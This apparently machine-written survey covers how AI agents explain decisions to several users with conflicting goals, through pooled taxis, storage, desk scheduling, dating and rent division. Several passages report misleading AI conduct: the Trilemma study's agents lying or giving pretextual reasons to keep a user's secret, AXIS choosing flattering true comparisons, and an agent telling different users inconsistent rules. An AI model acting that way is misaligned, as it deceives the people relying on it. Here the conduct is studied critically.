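# Explaining an AI agent's decisions to users with different goals

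## Several people relying on one AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that makes or carries out decisions to pursue a goal. Many agents decide for several people at once. For example, a ride-sharing service puts strangers into one car, a scheduling program sets teachers' hours, and an assistant in an office channel takes requests from a whole team. These people want different things, so the best decision for the group can be a bad one for the person who asks about it. Explaining the decision to that person is a fairly new problem in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of AI systems intelligible to people. Work on this problem draws heavily on economics and voting theory. Multi-agent research also counts the people as agents with their own goals and calls them "human user agents", though "users" is a plainer term.

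*AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a shared taxi. Bob orders a ride, and the agent proposes that he share it with Alice. His trip will take 30 minutes and cost $25, and the taxi will drop Alice off first, which may well annoy him. The agent could truthfully give Bob any of several other facts about the ride.

| What the agent could tell Bob | What it helps him do | Its drawback |
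|---|---|---|
| Alice's stop is on your route and adds 5 minutes to your trip | Judge what the decision costs him | Leaves out what the other order would cost Alice |
| Sharing saves you $10 | Decide whether to take the shared ride | Has no bearing on the order of the stops |
| Dropping you first would add 15 minutes to Alice's trip | Compare the order he got with the one he wanted | Hints at where Alice is going |
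| Alice is paying $30 | Check how the two fares compare | Reveals her fare |
| Alice teaches at 8 am and would be late | See why her minutes might count for more | Reveals her job and her schedule |
| Very few taxis are free at this hour | Correct a mistaken belief about the alternatives | Has no bearing on the order of the stops |

The $10 is enough if Bob only wants to know whether to take the ride, but it doesn't address his concern if he thinks the service has treated him badly. The 5 minutes and the 15 minutes together come closest to a reason for the order of the stops. They form a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?" by comparing the decision with the one Bob expected. But they are the reason only if the agent compared minutes, and Kraus and colleagues leave open what it compared. If it ranked the passengers by fare, both figures are true but don't explain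 its decision.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts a definition from older work in which an explanation assigns causal responsibility by identifying what caused the decision. Following a 2019 survey by Miller, the paper also treats explanation as a process in which one party passes on information and the other compares possible causes until one accounts for the event. A justification, by contrast, argues that a decision meets accepted norms. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) point out that a justification need not be connected to how the system reached the decision. They call this connection faithfulness, the degree to which an account matches the logic that produced the result.

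### Different outcomes, different questions

Bob wants a short ride and Alice wants to reach her class by 8. These are outcome goals, and they conflict here because only one passenger can get out first. An explanatory goal is a person's reason for wanting an explanation, such as planning the morning, checking that the service treats people fairly, objecting, or finding a fault.

People can share an outcome goal but want different things explained, or the reverse. Two colleagues going to the same door have the same outcome goal, but one may only want to know whether she will make her meeting, while the other suspects that the service favours higher fares. Bob and Alice want the stops in opposite orders but could both ask the same question about fairness.

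An explanation can do very little to resolve conflicting outcome goals. For example, no message can get Bob out of the taxi first. Differing explanatory goals seem easier to handle because the agent can answer each person separately, but separate answers cause problems once people compare them.

The explainer also has purposes. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) observe that developers of systems that make one-off decisions tend to take the purpose of an explanation as given, such as showing which input features mattered. An agent that acts over time might explain its decisions to challenge one user or to get a team to cooperate.

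### Who receives the explanation

Bob and Alice are participants, because the decision affects them and takes their preferences into account. In *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) survey ways to explain decisions in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for combining the preferences of self-interested people. They distinguish participants from decision-makers, who can override the agent. Their example is the staff of a refugee resettlement agency, who may change the placement that a program proposes. The staff need to know the downside of a change, so the software shows them how an employment score moves when they reassign a family. Outside auditors, who do not use the agent, check that it applied the same rules every time, so they learn almost nothing from a single taxi ride.

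Developers want to find faults. *GFGE* (2026) notes that a developer may inspect a model's data or structure, while an affected user asks why something happened and what could change it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) adds that developers need fine technical detail, while people who make high-stakes decisions in real time need something they can act on quickly. It also warns against sorting recipients by job title, since a developer and a data scientist often want the same thing. Needs vary more in medicine. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) says that three readers of the same evidence about one prediction need three different accounts: the clinician inspects how much each factor contributed, the patient needs accessible language that does not alarm, and the data scientist studies the behavior of the method that assigns the contributions.

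An explanation that helps a developer a great deal can be useless to an ordinary user, as Rosenfeld and Richardson say, and sometimes it can do harm if it reaches the wrong person. They cite security systems, where an explanation written for the designer is dangerous if an attacker gets it. A pooled taxi has a milder version of this problem, since the dispatcher can reasonably see Alice's timetable but Bob perhaps should not.

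### Why this is harder than explaining a classifier

Much early work in explainable AI dealt with classifiers, programs that sort an input into a category, such as a loan application into "approve" or "reject". Everyone knows that a classifier is meant to be right as often as possible, so an explanation can assume that aim and show which features of the application counted. Bob cannot assume he knows the aim of the agent he relies on.

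What he lacks is the agent's objective function, the quantity that it maximises or minimises when it weighs the users' preferences together. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give a general form, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, U_i(a)$$

Here $a$ is a possible action, $U_i(a)$ measures how well that action serves user $i$, and $w_i$ is the priority somebody assigned to that user. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions allowed by the rules on authority and access to information.

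Suppose $U_i$ is the negative of the delay in minutes. Dropping Alice off first then scores $-5w_{Bob}$ and dropping Bob off first scores $-15w_{Alice}$, so Alice goes first unless a minute of Bob's time counts for more than three of hers. Bob sees only the order of the stops, and he cannot infer the weights from it because the same order could result from equal weights, double weight for Bob, weights in proportion to the fares, or a different objective, such as keeping the longest delay as short as possible.

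The answer also depends on people other than the one who asks. Suryanarayana and colleagues contrast Bob with a rejected loan applicant, who can at least learn what would improve her chances next time. They argue that mechanism design can offer nothing equivalent. That seems a little too strong, since Bob might learn that a taxi was free ten minutes earlier. But the usual advice to change something about oneself doesn't help him, because his place in the order depends partly on Alice's timetable.

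Most of the causes are also of no use to Bob. A service that matches several hundred passengers at once uses all their positions, so who Bob rides with may depend on people across town. Kraus and colleagues expect that as more people are involved, there will be more irrelevant material and the relevant part will be harder to pick out.

Disclosing the full objective function would not settle the matter either, because people can dispute the function itself. Suppose a third passenger, Dana, joins the taxi, and the agent must either delay Bob by 12 minutes or delay Alice and Dana by 7 minutes each. Bob waits if the agent minimises total delay (12 minutes against 14), but Alice and Dana wait if it minimises the longest individual delay (7 minutes against 12). Sensible people defend both rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more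 options can meet a short list of fairness conditions simultaneously, and voting theory still has several competing rules. Suryanarayana and colleagues conclude that users can easily challenge any such decision, so a good explanation must also show what is wrong with the alternatives.

Agents also decide repeatedly, and users often care about an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Five extra minutes in the taxi on Tuesday hardly matter to Bob, but being dropped off last every morning might. Even a faithful explanation of Tuesday's ride won't tell him whether that will happen. Baier and colleagues make the related point that methods borrowed from classifiers can show which features influenced a single action without showing how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective.

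Agents built on large language models may have no written objective function to disclose. Developers train these models mostly on conversations with one user, and Yang and colleagues suspect that, without an explicit rule for settling conflicts, the models may favour assertive wording or the roles that appear most often. In their tests of 26 models, even leading ones frequently failed to keep their priorities stable when users' objectives conflicted. The researchers had fixed the correct priorities in advance, so the models were failing to follow a stated rule. The tests don't show whether the models would weigh people's interests sensibly without one.

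### Six requirements

An explanation in this setting has to be true, though people may need different amounts of detail. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that adequate understanding depends on the recipient and the purpose, but that what is true does not depend on what the recipient would like. The explanation must also leave a true impression. If the agent ranked passengers by fare and tells Bob only about the 5 and the 15 minutes, he will believe something false even though everything he heard was true.

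An explanation has to be relevant to the recipient's question and to what they can do with the answer, so it has to leave some things out. Zhu and colleagues allow simplification as long as it preserves the relationships that matter for the intended use. For Bob's complaint about the order of the stops, that relationship would be how his delay compares with Alice's.

An agent that serves several people has to explain the trade-offs it makes between them. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that combining several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities won. Anyone who loses out should be able to learn that they did, roughly how much they lost, and who benefited.

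Sometimes there is hardly any trade-off to report. In another example from Kraus and colleagues, Bob and Alice are teachers who need four hours each and cannot teach at the same time. Alice can start at 8 am but cannot teach after 2 pm, and Bob can teach only between 9 am and 4 pm. The agent gives Alice 8 am to noon and Bob noon to 4 pm, although both would rather work in the middle of the day. Eight hours of teaching have to fit into the eight hours between 8 am and 4 pm, so this is the only possible timetable if each teacher works in one unbroken block. It would mislead Bob to call his late finish a fair compromise between his wishes and Alice's, because the agent did not weigh them against each other.

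An explanation to one user also has to protect the others. The best reason to give Bob may be that Alice has a lecture at 8 am, but she may not want him to know that. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) examines this kind of conflict in a simulated workplace, where four employees leave the staffing of a project to their personal agents. Two of them have told colleagues in confidence that they avoid working with a certain engineer after repeated harassment, and the project requires one of the two to work with that engineer. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking what the actual obstacle is. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 135 pursued the private preference, and 107 of those either made false claims or presented some other true consideration as the real reason. Disclosure fell from 71% with no confidentiality instruction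 to 1% with a strong one, but most runs ended without a valid staffing plan.

The researchers deliberately removed easy ways to avoid the conflict between telling the truth and protecting a secret, so these figures don't estimate how often agents mislead people at work. They do make it hard to believe that agents will manage both by default. Each agent in the experiment was also guarding only its own user's secret, whereas an agent that serves several people holds all of their secrets.

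The agent's statements to different users have to be consistent. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) show formally how this can go wrong. They describe a decision as a triple $(x, f, y)$: the situation $x$, the rule $f$ the agent applied, and the outcome $y = f(x)$. A statement is deceptive if it implies a different triple from the real one, and the deception is material if the difference would change whether the listener accepts the decision.

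On the original two-person ride, minimizing the total delay and minimizing the longest delay both put Alice first. The agent could tell Bob it used one rule and tell Alice it used the other. Each message would fit everything its recipient can observe, but at least one would be false. Only a ride like the one with Dana, or a conversation between Bob and Alice, would expose the falsehood. Explanations should therefore be consistent across users as well as true, because users usually cannot inspect the rule but can compare what the agent told them.

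Users also need a way to contest the decision. Alice's class might start at 9 this week, for example, while the agent is working from an old timetable. According to Mirsky and colleagues, users must be able to find the assumptions behind an explanation, challenge them, and understand how the challenge changes the conclusion. The information they need depends on the standard by which they judge the decision. Abramowitz and Mattei call a decision transparent to someone who has enough information to tell whether it meets their standard. If Bob only cares that nobody has a long delay, the facts of the ride and the order of the stops are enough. If he cares which rule the agent follows, he needs the rule itself or some way to check it. A legal right to information about automated decisions, where he has one, may help him get it.

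### Four views

Researchers disagree about how to meet these demands and which should take priority when they conflict. Kraus and colleagues think that explanations should above all make people more satisfied with the decision, and they call this research programme xMASE. A second view, drawn from voting theory, is that explanations should show that the decision followed fair rules, whether or not they retrace the computation. A third is that each recipient's goal should determine what the explanation contains, so Bob, the dispatcher and the auditor would all get different ones. A fourth is that agents should rely less on finished explanations and let users see how the agent behaves across many situations and question it themselves.

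## The view that explanations should make people satisfied with the decision

An agent that balances conflicting preferences will make some people unhappy however well it does its job, and those people may stop accepting its decisions. The agent can still choose what to tell them. This is why Kraus and colleagues make satisfaction the aim of xMASE (explainable decisions in multi-agent environments).

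In their survey, Suryanarayana, Kraus and colleagues regard dissatisfaction as inevitable in such systems. Even when a decision is unfair to one participant, they think the explanation should show that the mechanism as a whole followed principles of fairness, and that the participant "needs to make peace with it". They add that explanations often have the most effect on people who got the result they liked least.

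There is also a practical argument for satisfying users, which *Explaining Ridesharing* (Zar, Hazon and Azaria, 2021) makes for pooled taxis. Few people choose pooled rides, although sharing cuts costs, congestion and emissions. If more people used the service, waits would be shorter and fares lower. A passenger who is satisfied and books again therefore helps other passengers too.

Someone can be satisfied with an explanation and still dislike the decision, and several of the studies below measured satisfaction with only one of them.

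### Generate, then select

Kraus and colleagues propose that the agent first generate a set of candidate explanations and then select the one that best suits the user in that situation.

The first stage depends on how the agent decides. If a neural network made the decision, existing explainable AI methods can identify the features that influenced it. A scheduling program can instead list the constraints that led to the timetable. The agent then discards whatever is irrelevant to this user, adds other people's relevant preferences and any relevant statement about fairness, and forms candidate explanations from different subsets of this material. For Bob's taxi ride, one candidate might include the $10 he saves and another the 15 minutes Alice would lose.

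In the second stage, a learned model estimates how much each candidate would change Bob's satisfaction with the ride. The agent puts the candidate that scores best into words and sends it. The model has to be personalized because the same explanation affects people differently.

Training such a model is difficult because an explanation's effect depends on the decision, the other people, the surroundings and what the user already believes. "This ride saves you $10" is useless if the ride saves time but no money. "No private taxi is free in your area" may help a lot, but only if it's true and Bob doesn't already know it. Researchers therefore have to collect each rating in the context of a particular decision. They can invent decisions and ask people to imagine them, or use simulations or real services, which is much harder.

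People can easily say which explanations they like, but Kraus and colleagues point out that a model trained on those answers predicts how much people will like an explanation. To predict satisfaction with the decision, researchers must show people the same decision with different explanations, and with none, and ask each time how satisfied they are with the decision.

An earlier project suggests that the effort could be worthwhile. Levinger, Hazon and Azaria (2018), in *Human Satisfaction as the Ultimate Goal in Ridesharing*, trained a neural network on people's satisfaction with rides and used it to assign passengers to taxis. Their method did better than optimal assignments based on a simpler model of satisfaction, and they concluded that a richer model matters more than a better assignment algorithm. However, they did not give passengers any explanations.

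### What to tell a passenger

Zar and colleagues worked on the second stage for pooled taxis. Their explanations compare the shared ride with a private taxi or public transport, and the agent has to decide which comparisons to mention.

They first asked what a perfectly rational agent would do. In their model, the agent knows the price $x$ of an alternative and can disclose it or stay silent, but may not lie. The passenger then estimates the price as $a$. The agent's payoff is $a$, since an expensive alternative makes the pooled ride look good. The passenger's payoff is $-(a-x)^2$, which rewards accuracy. If the agent stays silent, the passenger's best estimate is the average of the prices the agent would have withheld.

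Suppose private taxis for a trip cost anything from $10 to $20, with every fare equally likely. A passenger who inferred nothing from the agent's silence would guess $15, so the agent would gain by disclosing every fare above that. Silence then means that the fare is at most $15, so the passenger should guess $12.50, and the agent gains by disclosing fares above $12.50 too. The argument repeats until silence can only mean that the fare is $10. Zar and colleagues prove that this always happens, so the agent has to disclose every price except possibly the lowest.

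They doubted that real passengers reason this way, so they built a second agent, AXIS, that learns which comparisons to make. They wrote 17 statements. Sixteen compared the service's ride with a taxi or public transport, on time or cost, as an absolute or percentage difference, and from the point of view of either ride. The other was about saved carbon dioxide. In a first experiment, 343 people on a crowdsourcing site imagined that they worked for the ride service and picked the statements they thought would please the customer. The researchers kept six statements and collected choices about those from another 180 people. A small neural network trained on the choices was right about 75% of the time when predicting whether people would use a given statement.

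People tended to choose comparisons that would help sell the pooled ride. They preferred to compare its fare with a private taxi's and its travel time with public transport's, since it is usually cheaper than the first and faster than the second. For percentages, they preferred to state how much more the taxi costs rather than how much sharing saves, probably because the number is larger. If sharing saves 20%, the taxi costs 25% more.

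Another 156 people then rated imaginary rides from 1 to 7. Some saw the comparisons AXIS picked, and others saw all the prices and times the rational agent would disclose. Those who saw the AXIS comparisons rated the rides significantly higher. In a last experiment with 274 people, AXIS also beat an agent that picked comparisons at random, although both gave about 2.5 comparisons per ride.

The first result doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the rational agent gave plain figures while AXIS gave differences such as "83% more". The random agent also gave differences, so the last experiment is better evidence that the choice of comparisons matters. Neither experiment tested the personal model that Kraus and colleagues want. AXIS chooses comparisons by type of ride, without information about the passenger, and it learned from people's guesses about what would please someone else.

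It is also unclear how long the advantage would last. It seems to depend on passengers not asking why the agent left something out, and regular customers might start asking. *Information Disclosure for Increasing User Satisfaction From a Shared Ride* (2023), by the same three researchers, extends the model to agents that can lie. An agent that gains nothing from a lie still has to disclose everything. If lying merely carries a penalty, there are some equilibria in which the agent tells the truth but sometimes stays silent, and others in which it lies.

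### When the other person has to agree

In two-sided matching, such as dating or hiring, both people have to accept the match, so a user has reason to care about the other side's preferences. *Providing Explanations for Recommendations in Reciprocal Environments* (Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2018) tests whether an explanation should mention those preferences. On a dating site, a one-sided explanation gives reasons a woman might like the man recommended to her, and a reciprocal explanation adds reasons he might like her.

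In a study of 59 people using a simulated dating site where accepting a recommendation cost nothing, one-sided explanations led to higher satisfaction than reciprocal ones (4.00 against 3.57 on a five-point scale) and more trust in the system. Some of those who got reciprocal explanations felt uncomfortable reading what the other person supposedly saw in them.

The result reversed when a rejection reduced people's pay. Another 67 people earned three or four points for a positive reply to a message, lost three for a negative one, and were paid according to their score. With reciprocal explanations, they wrote to an average of 3.49 of the five people recommended, compared with 2.83 with one-sided explanations. They also trusted the system more but were not significantly more satisfied.

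Kleinerman and colleagues then ran the comparison on Doovdevan, an Israeli dating app, with 161 active users. Those who received reciprocal explanations wrote to 53% of the recommended people whose profiles they opened, compared with 36% for those who received one-sided explanations. For privacy reasons, the app did not let the researchers disclose anyone's preferences, so the reciprocal explanations added only that the user fitted what the other person was looking for and would probably get a reply. The difference was large among people who seldom sent messages (47% against 25%) and almost zero among frequent senders (60% against 57%).

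These results support fitting the explanation to the person and to what they stand to lose, but they give weaker support for making satisfaction the goal. The live experiment measured whether people sent messages but could not measure how they felt. In the simulation with a penalty for rejection, the explanations changed what people did without clearly changing their satisfaction.

### Comparing the decision with the one the user wanted

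AXIS compares a ride with other means of transport, so it cannot explain to Bob why Alice gets out first. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) presents CMAoE, a method for answering that kind of question. CMAoE applies whenever a central program, the solver, finds the best solution to a problem that involves several people's preferences.

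A user who dislikes a solution $S$ asks why it lacks some property $P$. CMAoE adds $P$ to the problem as a requirement and has the solver find a new solution $S'$. It also penalises every change from $S$, since a completely different solution would make the explanation long and hard to follow. The explanation is the difference between $S$ and $S'$, which shows what would have happened if the solution had $P$. The user can then ask about another property.

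The paper's running example is a storage room that several people share. Let $x_{a,i}$ be 1 if person $a$'s item $i$ goes into the room and 0 if it stays out, and let $u_{a,i}$ be the value of that item to its owner. The solver maximises

$$\sum_{a,i} x_{a,i}\,u_{a,i} + m$$

without exceeding the space in the room. Here $m$ is the number of stored items belonging to whoever has the fewest, and it gives the solver some reason to spread the space around.

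Alice asks why her bed is not in the room. CMAoE requires $x'_{Alice,bed} = 1$ and changes the objective to

$$\max \;\; \alpha\Big(\sum_{a,i} x'_{a,i}\,u_{a,i} + m'\Big) - \beta \sum_{a,i} z_{a,i}$$

The primes mark the new solution, and $z_{a,i}$ is 1 for every item that moves in or out and 0 for the rest. The weight $\alpha$ rewards a good solution and $\beta$ penalises changes.

Suppose Alice's bed is worth 2 to her, and the only way to fit it in is to remove Bob's bed, which is worth 4 to him. CMAoE can give Alice an abstract explanation, that her request would reduce the total value by 2, or a full one, that her bed would add 2 and the loss of Bob's would subtract 4. If $V$ is the value of the original solution and $m$ stays the same, the new solution scores $\alpha(V-2) - 2\beta$, where $2\beta$ is subtracted because two items have moved.

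The weights matter when there is more than one way to grant the request. Suppose, going beyond the paper's example, that three of Carol's boxes take up as much space as Bob's bed and are worth 1 each. Swapping them for Alice's bed would lower the group's total value by only 1 but move four items, for a score of $\alpha(V-1) - 4\beta$. CMAoE then picks Carol's boxes if $\alpha$ is more than twice $\beta$ and Bob's bed if it is less. The weights the developer chose would therefore determine whether Alice hears that Carol or Bob is in her way. Both comparisons are true, but neither is the only reason her bed is outside.

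Zehtabi and colleagues compared a version that prioritizes quality with one that prioritizes making few changes, using 100 questions for each of four kinds of problem. The two versions gave the same loss and the same number of changes for 67 of the storage questions, but for only 9 of the delivery route questions. The time needed to generate an explanation was usually within a factor of ten of the time needed to solve the original problem.

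The method assumes that some solution can satisfy the request. If only one timetable is possible, the teacher who wants to finish earlier would learn from it only that his request cannot be met.

### Did the explanations make people more satisfied?

Zehtabi and colleagues tested CMAoE on 207 computer science students with problems about storage, dividing up tasks, seating wedding guests and planning delivery routes. They deliberately gave each student a very bad outcome. In the storage problem, the student played Tal, one of seven people with a room of 55 units. Tal's bed takes up 25 units and is worth 4 to him, but the solver had stored only his computer and fan.

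Students rated their satisfaction with the solution and their desire to complain, read one of three explanations, and rated both again. The first explanation was a placebo, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The second was an abstract explanation that total utility would decrease if Tal got his wish. The third, full explanation included the size of the decrease, 13, and a list of what everyone would lose, including Ziv's fridge and table (worth 8) and Gefen's chair (worth 4).

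Each cell in the table gives mean satisfaction with the solution, then mean desire to complain, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Problem | Before | After the placebo | After the abstract explanation | After the full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.52 / 4.32 | 1.58 / 4.11 | 2.20 / 3.79 | 2.77 / 2.97 |
| Sharing out tasks | 1.79 / 3.82 | 1.63 / 4.00 | 2.70 / 2.67 | 2.59 / 2.89 |
| Wedding seating | 1.14 / 4.42 | 1.40 / 4.15 | 2.18 / 3.77 | 2.54 / 3.42 |
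| Delivery routes | 2.14 / 3.89 | 2.04 / 3.64 | 2.63 / 3.29 | 2.92 / 2.85 |

Both real explanations did better than the placebo, which hardly changed anything, so the effect doesn't come from merely receiving a message. The evidence is weakest for sharing out tasks, where the differences between explanation types narrowly missed statistical significance. Satisfaction also stayed below 3, the midpoint of the scale, in every group, even after a full explanation. The researchers attribute this to the bad outcomes, which the explanations did not change.

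Students liked the full explanations more than they liked the solutions, with average ratings between 3.00 and 3.63. They liked the full explanations significantly more than the abstract ones only for wedding seating and delivery routes, perhaps because those problems are more complicated.

It is odd that the abstract explanation raised satisfaction by between half a point and one point. It tells Tal only that the total would decrease, and since the solver had already found the best total, the same sentence would fit almost any request. In slides for a 2023 conference, Kraus and colleagues ask why such messages help at all, and whether they are "cheap talk", the game theorist's term for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. They suggest that people may care about fairness as well as their own share, and that a message may change what they think the norm is or how much weight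 they give it. That seems plausible, since a reminder that other people have belongings too might soften Tal's annoyance without telling him anything new. These students gave up nothing real, though, and the effect could be smaller for someone who has.

The same slides describe a study in which an automated mediator proposed agreements to 57 people about where to put a bus stop or how to divide an inheritance. Explanations made people more willing to accept a proposal and less likely to make a counteroffer. The best explanation varied with the person and the scenario, which again supports using a personal model.

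In a second study, with 40 students and graduates, Zehtabi and colleagues compared CMAoE with counterfactual explanations, which tell users how different inputs would have got them what they wanted. They write that CMAoE raised satisfaction with the solution more, but their statistical tests don't support this. In the storage problem, satisfaction ended at 2.68 with CMAoE and 2.19 with counterfactuals, and the difference in improvement was not significant. In the wedding seating problem, neither explanation raised satisfaction. CMAoE did reduce the desire to complain more than counterfactuals did in the storage problem (3.05 against 3.81), and participants rated its explanations higher there. With so few participants, the study does little to settle which method is better.

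### Desks and team tasks

*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) describes EXPRES, a system that explains scheduling decisions at work. The researchers tried it out on assigning scarce office desks at the bank J.P. Morgan. The bank ranked four kinds of preference: a minimum number of days in the office, a desk on the day of an important meeting, a desk on the same day as a colleague, and a desk on a favourite day. The scheduler satisfies as many preferences of the first kind as it can, then as many of the second as it can without satisfying fewer of the first, and so on.

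Suppose an employee asks why she has no desk on Thursday, her favourite day. For each person who has a desk that day, EXPRES finds a satisfied preference that ranks at least as high as hers. If several qualify, it uses the highest. The explanation might be that two colleagues have meetings on Thursday and that meetings rank above favourite days. The researchers recommend grouping similar reasons and removing names where needed for privacy.

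If the colleague's preference matters only as much as hers, the reason suggests that another schedule the bank ranks just as highly would have given her the desk. This is useful for her to know, but it is unlikely to make her more satisfied.

Employees at the bank preferred these explanations to ones that people had written. Zehtabi and colleagues note that the study measured this preference, so it doesn't show whether employees became happier with their desks.

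*'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) is about a team that has to divide up tasks. An AI system simulates the team's negotiation, because real negotiation takes time and people often don't know how burdensome a task is for their colleagues. The simulated members take turns proposing a division, and each accepts or rejects it based on what they could expect from later rounds. The system works backwards from the last possible proposal to find a division that everybody would accept.

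A member who is unhappy with the result can propose another division. The system then uses part of the simulated negotiation to show why that division would fail, for example because a colleague would reject it and the negotiation would end with a worse result for the member. The system discloses as little as possible about the colleague's costs. Explanations are often longer when the member has underestimated those costs, because there is more to correct.

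In the researchers' studies, most people found the proposed divisions fair, and those who objected found the explanations understandable and convincing. A division counts as "fair" here if each person considers it fair to them, which is a weaker claim than that it is just. The guarantee depends on the system knowing everyone's costs, and the researchers assume that the system is truthful and does not exploit what people don't know.

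### Contentment as the target

Kraus and colleagues assume that an agent trying to satisfy people gives "only true explanations", and they list truthfulness and the ethics of concealing information among the questions to study. Zar and colleagues impose the same condition on AXIS, arguing that false information is usually illegal or bad for the agent's reputation.

But an agent can follow this rule and still mislead people through its choice of facts. In an example from Zar and colleagues, a pooled ride costs $7.53 and takes 13 minutes, a private taxi costs $13.83 and takes 12, and public transport costs $2.50 and takes 26. AXIS told the passenger that she had saved $6.30 compared with a taxi, that a taxi would have cost 83% more, and that she had saved 4 minutes compared with public transport. (The figures given imply 13 minutes, so the example contains a mistake.) It left out that public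 transport would have cost a third as much. The researchers call these explanations much more compelling, and they surely serve the interests of a company that sells pooled rides.

AXIS doesn't explain the agent's decision, as Zar and colleagues acknowledge. They describe it as persuasive technology that makes passengers feel better about a choice they have already made. If satisfaction is the only measure of success, there is no reason to prefer an explanation of the decision to a good advertisement.

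Kleinerman and colleagues found direct evidence that the less faithful explanation can score higher on the measure. Before their main experiments, they compared two ways of explaining a recommendation. The first reflected how the algorithm actually worked, which was by counting the messages a user had sent to people with each attribute. The second picked the attributes that best predicted whether the user would write to someone whose profile he had seen.

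A man might look at 18 non-smokers and write to six of them, and write to all four slim women he sees. The first method gives "never smokes" as the reason for a recommendation, because he wrote to more non-smokers. The second gives "slim", because he wrote to a larger share of the slim women he saw. People who got the second kind of explanation were more satisfied with the recommendations (3.57 against 3.14) and more confident that they understood why the system had made them (3.97 against 3.41).

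The second explanation may well describe the man's taste better, which would account for its appeal, but it misstates why the system recommended this woman. The researchers chose it for all their later experiments, including the one on the live app, where the algorithm compared users' message histories and did not use such attributes.

This objection applies less to CMAoE, because its comparison comes from the same objective that produced the decision. But Zehtabi and colleagues count a weaker desire to complain as a success. That was reasonable in their study, because every solution was the best one available under the solver's objective. A deployed agent will sometimes work from an old timetable or a wrong price. An explanation that also made people less inclined to complain in those cases would hide the error, and a study with only correct solutions cannot test whether that happens.

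The view still has much in its favour. Somebody has to lose, and a person who learns that his bed would push out four other people's belongings has a good reason to mind less. In most of the problems, the full explanation raised satisfaction more than the abstract one, so the details probably helped. Designing explanations without any regard for how people feel after reading them would also be odd.

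One possible repair is to require the whole comparison to be truthful, not just each statement in it. An agent that mentions the price of one alternative would then have to give the prices and travel times of all of them. This would probably make people somewhat less satisfied. In the ridesharing experiment, the rational agent disclosed those figures, and passengers rated the same rides lower.

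## The view that explanations should show that fair rules were followed

People's satisfaction with a decision doesn't reliably show that it was fair, so researchers from voting theory and mechanism design tend to start from the rules behind the decision. An agent can't give every passenger the best possible ride, but it can give Bob a reason that Alice and Dana could also accept, such as that it counts everyone's minutes equally. Bob may still dislike the order of the stops but have no objection to how the agent chose it.

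Mechanism design provides many such reasons. The survey by Suryanarayana and colleagues describes two main branches of the field. In one, researchers start with axioms, which are precise statements of norms such as fairness and efficiency, and look for solutions that satisfy them. In the other, they look for the solution that scores best on some objective, such as expected revenue. Economists have mostly used axioms to design rules and choose between them. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia argued in 2019 that the main use of axioms should be to explain results to participants.

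Psychological research gives this view some support. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reviews research finding that people may judge the same outcome fair or unfair depending on the process behind it, and that a fair process can make even an unfavourable outcome seem fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports a similar finding from groups whose members had a say through interviews, voting or both. Their willingness to abide by a decision depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it felt justified and transparent. The second finding comes from participants' own accounts, though, and one participant linked his sense of being heard to whether the decision had gone his way.

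An explanation can show that a decision satisfies norms without retracing the computation, and several methods in the survey ignore the procedure altogether. For example, if a program assigns rooms to housemates and splits the rent, the claim that nobody would rather have someone else's room at its price is true or false regardless of which program produced the result.

An agent can also appeal to one person's stakes. It might tell a housemate that her room is worth $200 a month more to her than she pays. That may persuade someone who cares mostly about her own share, but it gives the other housemates no reason to accept the division. Of the 19 works in the survey's table, 14 appeal to norms, and only five of those include a study with users.

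### Three rooms for three dollars

Two norms often come up when people divide things. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. Herreiner and Puppe (2007) trace this definition to an economist's work from 1967. A division is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. When people split rent, each person's share is a room together with its price, and how well they do is usually measured as the room's value to them minus that price.

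The survey gives an example of how badly these norms can serve someone. Three housemates share a flat with three rooms and a total rent of $3. Each wants a different room, which they value at $3, and values the other two at nothing. One solution gives everybody the room they want but charges the first housemate $3 and the other two nothing. The first housemate gains nothing, because she pays $3 for a room she values at $3. If she swapped, she would pay nothing for a room she values at nothing, so she would still gain nothing. She therefore has no wish to swap, and neither do the others, who each gain $3. The division is envy-free even though one person pays the whole rent.

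Envy-freeness doesn't help choose how to split the rent here. A housemate who switched rooms would lose $3 of value, so nobody would switch to save $3 or less. The rents total $3, so as long as none is negative, no two can differ by more than $3. Every such split is therefore envy-free if all three housemates have the rooms they want. Every split is also Pareto efficient, because one housemate can pay less only if another pays more.

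The first housemate can accept both norms, check the arithmetic, and still feel cheated. An equal split would satisfy the same norms and leave each person $2 better off. The justification shows that her rent is permissible but doesn't answer her question of why she should pay $3 rather than $1.

One answer is to add a second norm for choosing among the envy-free divisions. The maximin solution is the one that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, which here means $1 each. Gal, Mash and colleagues (2017), in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, tested it with users of Spliddit, a website that divides rent, goods and chores. Users who were shown divisions of their own rents judged the maximin solution significantly fairer than arbitrary envy-free ones. Spliddit has used it since April 2015. This is good evidence that people see large differences between divisions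 that are all envy-free. It is weaker evidence about whether an explanation helps, because the divisions themselves differed.

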